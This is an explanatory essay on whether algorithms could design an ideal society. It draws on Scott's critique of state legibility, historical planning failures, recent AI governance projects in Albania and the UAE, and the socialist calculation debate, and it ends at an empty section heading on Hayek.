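# Can algorithms specify a perfect social order? Utopian engineering and its critics

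## What a complete design for society would have to contain

Utopian engineering is the attempt to rebuild a whole society to match a blueprint of its ideal state. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted it with piecemeal engineering, which makes limited, reversible reforms aimed at particular evils and checks the results of each. Writers had been drawing up utopian blueprints for more than two thousand years before Popper, usually expecting philosophers, scientists or psychologists to carry them out. Computers raised the hope that a machine could work out the right order for a society and keep it running, because it could hold more information than any ministry and search through more possible arrangements. That hope has revived an old debate about central economic planning, and advances in AI have extended it to law and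 government.

A social order is "perfect" here if no feasible alternative does better by the blueprint's standard. Much of the dispute is about where that standard comes from.

Most planning is not utopian. A transport authority planning a tram network thirty years ahead may use a lot of mathematics, but it takes property law, wages, schools and families as given, and if the trams run empty, the rest of the city still functions. A person can also have ideals without being a utopian engineer, for example by believing that nobody should go hungry and judging every budget by that belief, without any picture of the finished society. Using an algorithm for a single task is not utopian engineering either. Hospitals use matching programs to arrange kidney exchanges between incompatible donor-patient pairs, but doctors and regulators choose the criteria, and a patient can decline the kidney.

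Utopian engineering tries to fit all of a society's main institutions to one fixed model of the good society, and officials judge each change by whether it brings society closer to that model. Some projects are borderline, such as a five-year plan that covers an entire economy but leaves religion and the family alone. The political scientist James C. Scott calls the outlook that often lies behind utopian projects "high modernism", a strong confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific principles.

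### The steps, from description to correction

Housing is only one part of a society, but it is enough to show what the designer would have to do.

1. **Description.** The designer needs a record of the society: its households, its dwellings, and who lives where.
2. **Knowledge.** Much that matters is in no register. A widow will not leave her street because a neighbour looks in on her every morning, and only the tenants know which roofs leak.
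3. **Goal.** Equal space, free choice, low cost and keeping neighbours together pull in different directions, and someone has to settle how much each counts.
4. **Target.** The goal has to become a quantity that a program can maximise, such as the share of households with at least one room per person.
5. **Computation.** The program searches for the allocation and the building programme that score highest within the limits of land, labour and materials. A careful designer would then try the result in a simulation, or in one town.
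6. **Implementation.** Families have to move and builders have to build, and they respond to the rules as they do so. Some will register a grandmother at an address where she does not live.
7. **Correction.** Someone has to notice what went wrong and have the power to change it, including the power to change the goal.

A complete design has to cover work, schooling, medicine, law and everything else at once, because these parts of society interact. For example, where people live affects which jobs they can take.

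Economists can write the first five steps compactly. Let s be the present state of society, r a set of rules and allocations, and f a model of how people respond, so that f(r, s) is the resulting state. A social welfare function W gives each state of society a numerical score. The planner then looks for the feasible r that maximizes W(f(r, s)).

An optimiser only searches, using s, f and W as inputs, and its answer is best only relative to them. If s omits the widow's neighbour, or W counts rooms when people cared more about company, an exact solution can still make people worse off. A faster computer improves the search, and better data may improve s and f, but neither directly helps to determine which W is right.

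The formula also assumes that r takes effect as soon as it is announced. In a more realistic version, the planner applies some rules, observes the new state, revises s and f, and solves again. Repeating these steps lets the planner correct some errors, but an error in W has to be corrected from outside the process, because the planner judges every result by the same W.

### Earlier blueprints and who was to decide

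Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BCE, assumes that there is a single Good that reason can know, and that people differ by nature in the work that suits them. The ideal city therefore has rulers, soldiers and producers. The rulers and soldiers own no private property and hold their families in common, so that no private interest competes with the city's. Philosophers make the decisions, after a long selection in which they study mathematics for ten years and philosophical argument for five, serve in lesser offices for fifteen, and begin to rule at about fifty. Plato thought even these rulers could make mistakes. In Book VIII they miscalculate the proper season for breeding the next generation, and the city begins to decay. Plato describes the decline at length but offers no procedure for repairing it.

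Jeremy Bentham added a common measure of value. His *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) sets out how to judge an act or a law by the pleasure and pain it causes. For each person affected, the legislator weighs every pleasure and pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, allows for the further pleasures or pains it tends to bring, and strikes a balance. The legislator then adds up the balances. Bentham assumed that only pleasure and pain have ultimate value, and that one person's total can be added to another's. He did not expect anyone to work through the method strictly before every law. He matters here because he wrote down something like a target, though he left no plan of an ideal city.

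Henri de Saint-Simon thought the purpose of society was useful production, and concluded that people who understood production should direct it. In 1803 he proposed a "Council of Newton" to lead humanity, with three members each from mathematics, physics, chemistry, physiology, literature, painting and music. By 1820 he preferred a parliament in which engineers and artists would propose projects, scientists would examine them and leaders of industry would carry them out. Friedrich Engels later credited him with the idea that rule over people would give way to the administration of things. Saint-Simon's scheme left little room for political argument because he thought society's purpose was already clear.

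Of the four, B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948) most resembles an engineer's manual. It describes a community of about a thousand people governed by six unelected Planners. Skinner, a psychologist, assumed that rewards shape behaviour. His founder, Frazier, treats it as uncontroversial that the good life consists of health, little unpleasant work, a chance to use one's talents, friendship and rest. Unlike Plato's city, the community experiments on itself and drops practices that fail. But the Planners judge what counts as failure, and because the community trains its children from infancy to like the life it offers, their contentment is weak evidence that the life is good.

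All four writers assume the goal and argue about who can serve it best. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, the journalist Kayser-Bril finds another assumption behind the current enthusiasm for machines that govern, which is that human activity can be translated completely into information a machine can use. He traces this assumption to Thomas Hobbes's picture of the state as an artificial man. Anyone who accepts it can blame the failure of Soviet planning on weak machines.

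### What an algorithm could be asked to do

An algorithm can act as an adviser, an optimiser or an author. An adviser forecasts, summarises or drafts, and people decide what to do with the output. An optimiser receives a goal from people and computes the rules or allocations that best serve it. Only an author would fully specify a social order, because it produces the goal as well as the rules.

In practice these roles overlap. If officials approve drafts without reading them, their adviser is in effect more than an adviser. If an optimiser is given an instruction as vague as "improve the quality of life", someone or something has to define quality of life, and doing so is part of the author's work.

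The type of algorithm matters as well as its role. Some algorithms are rules that people write line by line, like the formula in a tax code, so a citizen can point to the line they object to. In mathematical optimisation, people set a target and a list of constraints, and a solver finds the best solution. People can inspect the target, but they may not foresee how the solver will meet it. Learned models, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, get their behaviour from training. Engineers choose the data and the training objective, and the process then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers that nobody wrote and that are hard to interpret. An official at an appeal hearing can read out a benefit formula but has no comparable rule to read out from a learned model, even when the model's results are better.

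Role and method vary independently. A language model that drafts a bill is a learned model in an adviser's role. A planner could combine methods, using a learned model to predict how people respond (the f in the formula) and a solver to choose the rules.

### What governments had delegated by late 2026

The governments of Albania and the United Arab Emirates made unusually large claims about AI in 2025 and 2026. In both cases, the system that people already used or were going to use was much closer to an adviser than the publicity suggested.

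Albania's Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's public services portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as minister for artificial intelligence, with a role in public procurement. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported the following month that he had promised a new era of clean government, in which public tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

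Diella's legal position was more modest. The Albanian Government's cabinet list does not include Diella among the ministers, but records that Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry of that name. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* also noted Diella's absence from the presidential decree. Rama later played down the role. According to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*, he said, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" and described Diella as a tool for processing data and answering quickly.

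A year after Albania announced its AI "minister", Diella, its role in tenders was still unclear. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), an EFE report, cites an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which was told by the head of Albania's procurement agency that the project was "still in development" and its technical specifications were barely finished. The economy minister has spoken of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to an undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. When the government introduced a new model of centralised purchasing, Diella's visible contribution was a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

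Even a finished Diella would be far from a complete design, because judging tenders is only one task in one branch of administration. People would still decide what the state should buy and what makes a bid good. The case is more useful as a warning about the people around a system. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. ABC Color adds that there is no sign so far that anyone used Diella itself for the alleged scheme.

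Kayser-Bril argued early on that such software could make corruption safer for the corrupt, since an insider who altered the code or the training data could favour a bidder without leaving a trace. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama later promised, while announcing a second procurement system called Gjoni, that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. Manual checks answer part of the objection by letting a losing bidder read every page of the file, but the bidder could not tell from the file alone why a learned model scored one bid above another.

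The Emirati project is more ambitious on paper. In January 2026 the government published a white paper on what it calls regulatory intelligence. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes the centrepiece as a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's regulatory system. The twin would monitor changes, propose amendments to laws and simulate their effects on the economy and society. In the formula above, it would supply versions of s and f and a stream of candidates for r. People would still judge the results, since under the white paper's framework AI assists legislators and humans make the decision at every critical point.

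In November 2026 the government was still building the system. According to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a report of a speech by the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, the system is meant to link legislation with court rulings, public services and public opinion. It would also find gaps in the law, propose drafts for specialists to review, and track enforcement and impact. The government hopes to release it in 2027 and to shorten the legislative cycle by up to 70%. Al Hammadi also wants to judge laws by their effect on people's quality of life, but someone still has to turn that goal into a target.

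The plan covers most of the seven steps, at least in outline, but falls well short of a complete design. It would amend laws within an existing constitution, and no algorithm would choose what the laws are for. Whether people keep a substantial role will depend on how the plan works in practice. A much shorter cycle could leave less time for the human review that the framework relies on.

A separate Emirati commitment concerns administration more than lawmaking. In April 2026 the Cabinet set a goal of moving half of federal sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* reports this goal and the creation of an AI and data authority that answers to the Cabinet. If the government meets this goal, software would handle many individual decisions under rules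 and purposes that ministers had set.

### Competence and the right to decide

Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence. She said a faster licence has to come with fair treatment, a way to find out who is responsible, and a way to object to a wrong or biased decision. These requirements are only partly about whether the software works.

"Trust" here covers two questions. The first is whether a system is competent, meaning that its forecasts come true, its plans work and its errors are rare. Tests and a track record can answer that, at least in principle. The second is whether it has the right to decide, so that people have reason to accept its decisions even when they disagree. Evidence of accuracy alone does not settle this, just as a surgeon who knows exactly which operation a patient needs may still have no right to perform it without consent.

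In Plato's city, knowledge of the Good entitles philosophers to rule. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls this step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy, because a person can be right without being anyone's boss. Joseph Raz, by contrast, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate when people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, by following its directives than by judging for themselves. On that account, competence counts towards authority, and a sufficiently good algorithm might have some. But Raz's test applies separately to each person and subject, and he excepted matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. An algorithm might pass the test for drug doses or traffic lights, but passing it for every institution in a society, and for everyone in it, would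 be far harder.

Both questions are open in Albania. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence of Diella having become an autonomous decision-maker, so there is little competence to assess. ABC Color reports that the opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who answers for any decisions Diella may take. Rama is responsible for the virtual ministry, but that does not clearly make him legally liable for a particular contract award, and a more accurate model would not settle who is liable.

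## Describing a society: legibility and what it leaves out

Before a planner can compute anything, officials have to turn the society into records. The best-known account of how they do this, and how it can go wrong, is Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott set out to explain why states often clash with people who move around, such as hill farmers in Southeast Asia who clear new plots every few years. He concluded that such people are hard to tax or conscript because officials cannot reliably find and count them. He used the term "legibility" for how easily an authority can understand a society through standard records, maps and categories, and these people's societies have little of it.

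In Scott's account, the process starts with an authority that needs simple records. A king who wants taxes from a thousand villages has to compare places he will never visit, and local customs make comparison hard. In eighteenth-century France, a pint was 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. Farmers in many places measured land by the days it took to plough. For a stony hillside, this was more informative to them than area, but it was of little use to a distant tax office.

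Officials record only what they need. A village may let one family grow crops in a field, let another graze animals there after the harvest, and let anyone gather the dropped grain. A cadastral map, which tax offices use to record who owns which land, shows only the field's boundary, its area and one owner.

Finally, the authority changes society to fit its records. Courts enforce the map, so the named owner can fence the field and shut out the family with the grazing right. A generation later the map is accurate, because the rights it omitted have disappeared. Surnames sometimes spread in a similar way. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines had local officials hand out surnames from a printed catalogue, because many Filipinos had no surname that officials could use in tax lists.

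Every description leaves things out, usually without harm, as when a tourist map omits the drains. Scott worried about descriptions backed by enough power to remove from the society itself whatever they leave out.

### Forests that were easy to count

His fullest example is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared that wood was running short and wanted to know how much revenue their forests could yield each year without being depleted. They cared mainly about timber and firewood. Peasants used the same forests to graze animals, cut branches for fencing and bedding, gather fruit and medicinal plants, and collect bark for tanning, but hardly any of this appeared in the accounts.

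The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann devised a way to count a stand of trees. He sent assistants through it in a line, each carrying a known number of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They hammered a nail of the right colour into every tree they passed. At the end Beckmann subtracted the leftover nails from the starting number. Other foresters worked out how much wood a standard tree of each size contained, which made the yield of a whole forest a matter of arithmetic:

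Y = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + n₅v₅

Here n is the number of trees in each size class and v is the wood in a standard tree of that class. Mushrooms, grazing and soil add nothing to Y.

A mixed old forest fits this formula badly, since two trees of the same girth can differ a lot in shape and species. Foresters therefore began to grow forests that fitted it better. They cleared the underbrush, felled the mixed stands and planted straight rows of same-age trees of a single species, often Norway spruce. A small crew with written instructions could look after such a forest, and a clerk could forecast its yield from an office.

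The first plantings did very well because spruce grows fast, sells well, and benefited from soil that the old forest had built up over centuries. But spruce takes around eighty years to mature, so the foresters who planted the first crop did not live to judge the second. Scott cites the forester Richard Plochmann, who reported that pure spruce commonly lost 20 to 30% of its production over two or three generations. With little undergrowth, the forest had fewer birds and insects and a thinner, less varied litter to feed the soil. Its rows of identical trees were also vulnerable to pests and storms. To restore some of what they had removed, foresters hung nesting boxes for birds that had once lived in hollow trees, and schoolchildren tended ant colonies for release into the woods.

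Germans still argue about these plantations. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022), which reposts part of a *Science* article by Gabriel Popkin, describes a hillside near the town of Schwenda where neat rows of Norway spruce gave way to brambles in open sun within four years. Popkin says climate change triggered the wider dieback. A mixed forest would have faced the same heat, so the recent losses are weaker evidence for Scott than the earlier decline in yields.

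Scott's version also oversimplifies a little. Foresters were rarely as rigid as their models, and they were debating single-species stands long before anyone spoke of biological diversity. Some of them saw the problem but found it hard to prove, because by the agreed measure the plantations succeeded for a working lifetime. Peasants noticed their own losses immediately, but the accounts didn't include those losses.

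### When simplification becomes a disaster

All modern states simplify, and most of them do not starve their citizens. Scott thought that the worst disasters needed four conditions together:

- an administrative ordering of nature and society, which gives officials the records and categories to act on a large scale;
- a high-modernist ideology, which gives them the confidence to redesign what they have recorded;
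- an authoritarian state that is willing and able to force the design through;
- a weak civil society, meaning that churches, unions, newspapers and similar bodies are unable to resist.

If he is right, the harm should be smaller where some of the conditions are missing.

All four held in the Soviet Union. In the late 1920s its government faced about 25 million peasant households, whose harvests it could not measure and who held back grain when the official price was low. It wanted to replace them with large collective farms, each with a sowing plan and a delivery quota. Party brigades raised the share of households in collective farms from under 8% in October 1929 to more than half by the following March. The share fell sharply when Stalin briefly eased the pressure, then passed 90% by 1937. Many peasants killed their animals rather than surrender them, and the numbers of horses and cattle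 fell by roughly half between 1928 and 1933. State grain collections roughly doubled between 1928 and 1931, although the harvest had not grown. Most estimates of deaths in the famine of 1932–33 lie between 5 and 8 million.

Scott argues that collectivisation failed as a way of farming but gave the state more control, because it was much easier to take grain from a few hundred thousand farms with known managers than from millions of households. The case therefore fits awkwardly with a theory about well-meaning planners who described society badly. Stalin's government was also attacking a class of people. It deported about 1.8 million peasants in 1930 and 1931, and went on taking grain while villagers starved. Better information about the villages might have helped it take more.

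Tanzania's President Julius Nyerere had the kinder aim of bringing scattered farming families together in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water. Only a minority had moved by late 1973, when he ordered the whole rural population into villages by the end of 1976. Scott estimates that the campaign moved at least 5 million people. Officials preferred sites along main roads, with houses in rows. Scott reports that about 60% of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuited to permanent farming. Farmers who had known which of their fields stayed damp in a dry year now had to walk long distances to reach usable land.

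Food production fell, and Nyerere said that the money spent on food imports could have bought every family a cow. Drought hit in the same years, so villagisation alone does not explain the import bill. School attendance and literacy rose. Militias burned houses to make people leave, but the state was weaker than Stalin's and much less willing to kill. Some families drifted back to their old land. Two of Scott's conditions were present in a milder form, and the disaster was also milder.

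Brasília was built on the same ideology, but under an elected government rather than a dictatorship. Juscelino Kubitschek's government built Brazil's new capital in under four years on a thinly populated plateau and opened it in April 1960. Lúcio Costa's plan separated homes, offices and traffic, put most residents in similar apartment blocks, and eliminated street corners. It made little provision for the labourers building the city, who occupied land, protested and won recognition for their own settlements. According to Scott, 75% of the population lived in settlements outside the plan by 1980, and the planned city had fewer than half of the 557,000 residents its designers had expected.

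Unlike collectivisation in Ukraine, the plan for Brasília did not cause a famine, and UNESCO made the centre Costa designed a World Heritage Site in 1987. Critics call the city sterile and unequal, but one can say the same of many cities. The labourers could also change the plan by squatting next to the planned city, while Ukrainian peasants had no such way to change theirs.

These cases fit Scott's prediction, but they differ in too many other ways to establish it. One was a capital city built on nearly empty land, and the others were farming systems that fed millions of people. The comparison does suggest that force mattered at least as much as poor records. Better algorithms and data could improve the records but would not change the other three conditions.

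### Metis and the plan that depends on it

Much of what the records leave out is metis, Scott's term for practical skill that people learn in a particular place and find hard to put into rules. He contrasts it with techne, knowledge that people can set down as exact rules and principles. The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes both definitions in *High Modernism made our world*, published in Programmable Mutter. Metis comes from "long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks", such as piloting ships into one difficult harbour.

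Scott met an example in the Malaysian village where he did fieldwork. Red ants were ruining the fruit on a mango tree. An old man named Mat Isa knew that smaller black ants would fight them, ignore the mangoes, and nest in dry, curled palm fronds. He laid out fronds, waited for the black ants to fill them with eggs, and leaned them against the tree. The black ants won within about a week. Mat Isa's method depended on years of watching that kind of ant and tree, and on being there to see whether it was working.

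Scott's stronger claim is that formal plans depend on metis. Workers can slow down a factory without going on strike by following the rulebook exactly, because the rulebook never covered everything and production depended on people who knew when to ignore it. In the Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier make the same observation about modern offices. Staff learn to work with and around the rules, and a company can come to a halt if they do only what the rules require.

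The Soviet countryside showed this dependence on a large scale. Collective farmers were allowed small household plots, which by the 1970s took up around 3% of the sown land and supplied roughly a quarter of farm output. This comparison overstates how productive the plots were, since they specialised in valuable foods such as milk and vegetables and often used fodder from the collective. Still, people would have eaten much less well under the official system without them.

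A design learned from data can miss informal work that was never recorded. Suppose a hospital follows a written discharge procedure and its patients do well. Part of the reason may be that a nurse phones the frail ones the next day and doesn't record the calls. An analyst who has only the files will credit the procedure, and a planner who copies it to another hospital will leave out the calls.

Metis has limits too. Doctors relied on long practice when they bled their patients for centuries, but trials and statistics showed that bleeding did not help with most diseases. Metis is also shared unequally, as Scott concedes, and the few people who have it can use it against everyone else. Scott's argument overlaps with Friedrich Hayek's view that the knowledge an economy needs is spread among many people. But Hayek trusted markets to use that knowledge, while Scott, who had anarchist sympathies,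 did not.

### Simplifications that worked

Scott chose cases of failure, as his subtitle, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, makes clear. His book can therefore show how such schemes fail, but not how often. The blog Understanding Society defends him by arguing that his evidence, which ranges from garden diagrams in Guatemala to Le Corbusier's drawings, is so dense and varied that his thesis comes close to established fact. This is a reasonable defence of his account of each case, but a government still could not use the cases to estimate how likely its own scheme is to fail.

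Some sweeping, standardised schemes have done enormous good. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign used a standard vaccine and case reports across dozens of countries, but also a good deal of local knowledge. In its later years, vaccinators concentrated on finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, so they needed villagers to tell them who was ill and who had visited them.

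Standard measures are a similar case, as Scott's own evidence shows. French peasants before the Revolution asked for uniform weights and measures because a lord who controlled the local grain basket could enlarge it and collect more rent. The metric system made the country more legible to tax officials, but it also let peasants check what they owed. Simple public rules can protect people who lack the connections to manage complicated local ones.

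The best direct test of a legible design comes from Ohio. In *The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Property Institutions* (2011), the economists Gary Libecap and Dean Lueck compared two ways of dividing land across 39 counties. Virginia had reserved a large tract for its veterans of the Revolutionary War, who picked their own plots and described the boundaries by trees, streams and distances. Surveyors divided neighbouring land into a grid, mostly of square-mile sections. Which system each place got depended on this history rather than on its soil, so Libecap and Lueck could treat the difference as a natural experiment.

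Libecap and Lueck found that farmland on the grid was worth considerably more in the nineteenth century than land in irregular plots, after allowing for differences in the land itself, and the gap persisted into the twenty-first. The grid areas also had more roads, more land sales and fewer legal disputes. A buyer from another state could identify a square plot by its number, whereas the boundary of an irregular one might depend on an oak that had since fallen. The grid had drawbacks on hilly ground, where straight lines cut across ridges and streams, and Libecap and Lueck's theory predicts that its advantage shrinks there.

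This result counts against any claim that simplification is harmful in itself. It is less of a problem for Scott's argument about disasters, because the grid fixed the boundaries of each farm but let the farmer decide what to grow, when to plant and whether to sell, which left plenty of room for metis. Soviet and Tanzanian officials tried to make those decisions too. Land prices also leave out the Native peoples who had lost the territory before the settlers bought it. This omission doesn't bias the comparison, since they had lost the land on both sides of the boundary, but it shows that a successful measure can leave out something large.

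Later work has tried to measure legibility across whole countries. *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang, 2017) estimates it from the ages recorded in censuses. Where people and officials do not know exact ages, too many people are recorded as 30, 35 or 40. A small excess at these round ages suggests that the state knows its population well. Lee and Zhang argue that such knowledge helps a government to govern, because it can see who is not paying for things that everyone uses. But the excess also reflects schooling and familiarity with numbers, so it is hard to separate the effect of good records from the effects of an educated population.

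### Markets, and the missing alternative

Another dispute is over how much of this simplification is specific to the state. Scott wrote that large-scale capitalism also imposes grids and uniformity, except that for capitalists simplification has to be profitable. Nineteenth-century grain dealers, for example, sorted wheat from thousands of farms into a few grades so that they could trade it in bulk, and they could choose grades that favoured buyers over farmers.

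The economist Brad DeLong, reviewing the book, thought Scott had rediscovered the Austrian economists' case against central planning and was reluctant to admit it. The Schumacher Center for a New Economics likewise says that Scott denies any affinity with Hayek and Ludwig von Mises while giving evidence for their main point. Both are right about the overlap. But a grain dealer's grades also simplify, so preferring markets does not by itself avoid Scott's objection. The usual difference is that a farmer can look for another buyer, which matters less as the number of buyers falls.

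The anthropologist James Ferguson doubted that global capitalism produces grids. Preserved Stories' *The link between James C. Scott’s Seeing Like a State (1998)* summarises his 2005 argument that foreign investment in Africa had gone mainly into oil and mining in secure enclaves. An oil company off the coast of Angola has little need to map, count or educate Angolans. So a society's illegibility can be a form of freedom for its people, but it can also mean that nobody with money or power has any reason to notice them.

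Programmable Mutter criticises Scott more sympathetically. Farrell thinks Scott explains very well what goes wrong when planners treat a society as an engineering problem, but much less well what to do instead. Few people, even among peasants, want to go back to a society of peasant knowledge, and hospitals and pensions need large organisations with files. Farrell quotes the economist Suresh Naidu, who warns against taking Scott so seriously that complex societies become impossible. He reads Naidu as proposing to build high modernism "better and different". Algorithms that learn from detailed data are the most obvious candidate for doing this.

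### Does machine learning change the mechanism?

Nineteenth-century clerks simplified partly because they could not handle a form with ten thousand boxes, as a learned model can. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) call the use of such models to organise social, economic and political life "high-tech modernism". They accept that machine learning discards much less information than the old bureaucracies did. Netflix, for instance, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand small communities of taste, and what a person watches can move them between groups or even change the groups themselves.

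On their account, the main change is in feedback. People who know how an institution has classified them can object, organise or try to change the category. Until the 1970s, American lenders openly used race, sex and marital status to judge borrowers, and some refused loans in whole neighbourhoods, many of them Black, a practice known as redlining. Redlining was unjust, but anyone could see it on a map and campaign against it. Lenders then moved to individual credit scores, and later to models that can use signals as faint as the average battery level of a borrower's phone. A refused applicant may share a category with thousands of strangers and have no way of finding them. Meanwhile, the model adjusts to how people behave, whether or not they know it has classified them.

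Farrell and Fourcade support their interpretation with examples but do not measure how often people lose the ability to object. Laws can restore some of that ability. The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when they wrote, requires human oversight of systems for uses such as credit scoring and access to public benefits. But a reviewer who, like the applicant, cannot explain the category will struggle to say whether the applicant belongs in it.

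Raghavan and Schneier are more pessimistic, arguing that software repeats the simplifications Scott described, only faster and in far more places. A data structure, which organises information so that a program can use it, reduces a local café to a menu, a list of free tables and star ratings. When AI produces the categories and other software acts on them, the result may be legible to a machine but not to anyone in charge. People also start to adapt the world to the record, as in Scott's last step. For example, a restaurant in New York is named Thai Food Near Me because people type that phrase into search boxes.

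They conclude that more data and better algorithms will not fix this way of running a society, because the thinking behind it is at fault. That goes further than their evidence, which consists largely of irritating or slightly absurd consumer services. A badly named restaurant does far less harm than a famine. Payrolls and blood banks also depend on systems of records, and they work reasonably well.

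Optimists can reasonably reply that a model with rich data might infer that the widow in the housing example would suffer if she moved, using a pattern of calls, shopping trips and doctor's visits that no official had thought to look for. It would not need a box marked "relies on a neighbour". Programmable Mutter treats it as an open question whether machine learning can capture some of the tacit knowledge (things people know but cannot fully state) that written rules have always missed. Farrell points out that large language models are not rulebooks, though they do not have metis either.

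There is nevertheless a limit that no algorithm can pass. Let x be everything on record about a household, and let y be what the planner wants to predict, such as how much a move would harm it. The lowest average squared error that any model can reach is

E[Var(y | x)]

which is the average variation in y among households whose records are identical. A better algorithm can bring the error down towards this floor, but only a richer record can lower the floor. If the widow's neighbour simply knocks on the door each morning, the visits leave no trace. The widow then has the same x as a woman who knows nobody on her street, and the model has to give them the same score.

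Recording more, for example by putting a sensor on every door, would leave out a little less about the people covered. It would also give whoever holds the records more power over those people, and making the records accurate does not prevent this. In 1941, the city statistics office in occupied Amsterdam produced a map of where the city's Jews lived, with one dot for every ten people. The map, which Scott includes in *Seeing Like a State*, was accurate, and it helped the Germans plan deportations.

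Some of the missing information does not exist yet. Imagine that a German forester in 1850 had a modern learning system and a perfect record of every spruce since planting. His plantation data would all have come from the first generation, which was thriving, so the system would probably have recommended planting more. Soil tests might have given an earlier warning, but someone would first have had to suspect that the soil mattered. The same problem arises whenever a planner proposes something new on a large scale, because the records describe how people lived under the old arrangements.

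Even where rich data would help, institutions may not be able to use all of it. *Seeing Like a System* (2026), a working paper without peer review, argues that large organisations' need for systems they can audit and predict pushes them back towards simplified models, even when more flexible ones are available. The argument is conceptual and still needs testing, but an official who has to defend a refused benefit at an appeal has reason to prefer a simple formula.

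A designer therefore has to choose between categories that fit people closely and categories that people can understand and challenge. Techniques for explaining models may make this choice easier, though a short explanation of a complicated model leaves out some of what the model does. The designers of the planned Emirati system for drafting laws would face the same choice, and even its unusually full record would have gaps. If two neighbours settle a quarrel over a wall by talking, no court ruling records it, so the system's data on such quarrels would come mostly from neighbours who sue.

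## Collecting knowledge that is spread among people

A planner who finds gaps in the records can go and ask people. In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued for a century about whether asking could ever be enough. Their examples come from production, such as how much steel a country should make and which factories should get it, but a planner who assigns nurses to wards or children to schools needs the same kind of knowledge.

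### A blast furnace without a price

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owns all the means of production, meaning the land, machines and materials used to make other goods. He granted that the state could hand out coupons for food, clothing and cinema seats, and that people could swap them. If one cigar regularly went for five cigarettes, the planners would learn how people valued the two. But nobody can buy or sell a blast furnace when the state owns them all, so furnaces have no price, and the planners cannot work out what anything made with them has cost.

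Martinez, in *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?*, illustrates the difficulty with a choice between a floor of wood, ceramic or marble. In a market, the builder compares prices. If other people urgently need ceramic, its price rises and the builder turns to wood. A planner without prices may know exactly how much of each material is in stock and which floors would bear the load, but has no common unit for comparing a tonne of clay with a day of a carpenter's time. The planner therefore cannot tell which floor would take the least away from other uses.

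In a passage reprinted in the Mises Institute's *The Mises Reader*, Mises accepted that people can make such judgements directly when conditions are simple. A farmer deciding whether to mend a plough or dig a ditch can picture both results. The results are much harder to picture when a furnace makes steel for a machine that makes parts for buses.

### The planner as auctioneer

In the 1930s two socialist economists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, replied that a planning board can announce prices, so they do not have to come from sales. They took the idea from Léon Walras, a nineteenth-century economist who described prices moving up and down until buyers wanted exactly as much of everything as sellers offered. According to Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023), the reasoning was that if economists can write down how a market reaches its result, socialists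 can do the same calculation and then aim for a result they like better.

In Lange's version, households buy what they like in ordinary shops. The board sets the prices of steel, coal and other inputs. Managers of state firms choose the cheapest way to produce, and expand until the last unit costs as much to make as it sells for. If an input runs short the board raises its price, and if stocks pile up the board lowers it:

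new price = old price + k × (quantity demanded − quantity supplied)

Suppose that at a price of p, factories want 100 − 2p tonnes of steel and mills produce 3p. At a price of 15, factories want 70 tonnes but mills produce only 45, a shortage of 25 tonnes. With k at 0.1, the board adds 2.5 to the price, which cuts the shortage to 12.5. The shortage keeps halving each round as the price approaches 20. The board needs to know only the size of the shortage, not the two formulas.

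This was a clever answer to Mises, because the board uses what managers know about their own mills without collecting it. Lange also expected incomes to be more equal than under capitalism, since nobody would live off capital, and long-term investment to stop following passing moods about the future. He suggested putting up a statue of Mises in the socialist planning ministry, in gratitude for raising the problem.

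One technical difficulty is that a new price for steel also changes the demand for coal. The economist Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that in some economies with several linked goods, this kind of adjustment cycles forever. Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, had already raised a more practical objection in 1940. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises, Hayek asked what would stop managers from cheating and who would check that they had found the cheapest method. A market firm that misses a cheaper method risks losing its customers to a rival that finds it, whereas a state manager who applies Lange's rules to inflated costs can look efficient unless an inspector knows the mill as well as the manager does.

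### Hayek on time and place

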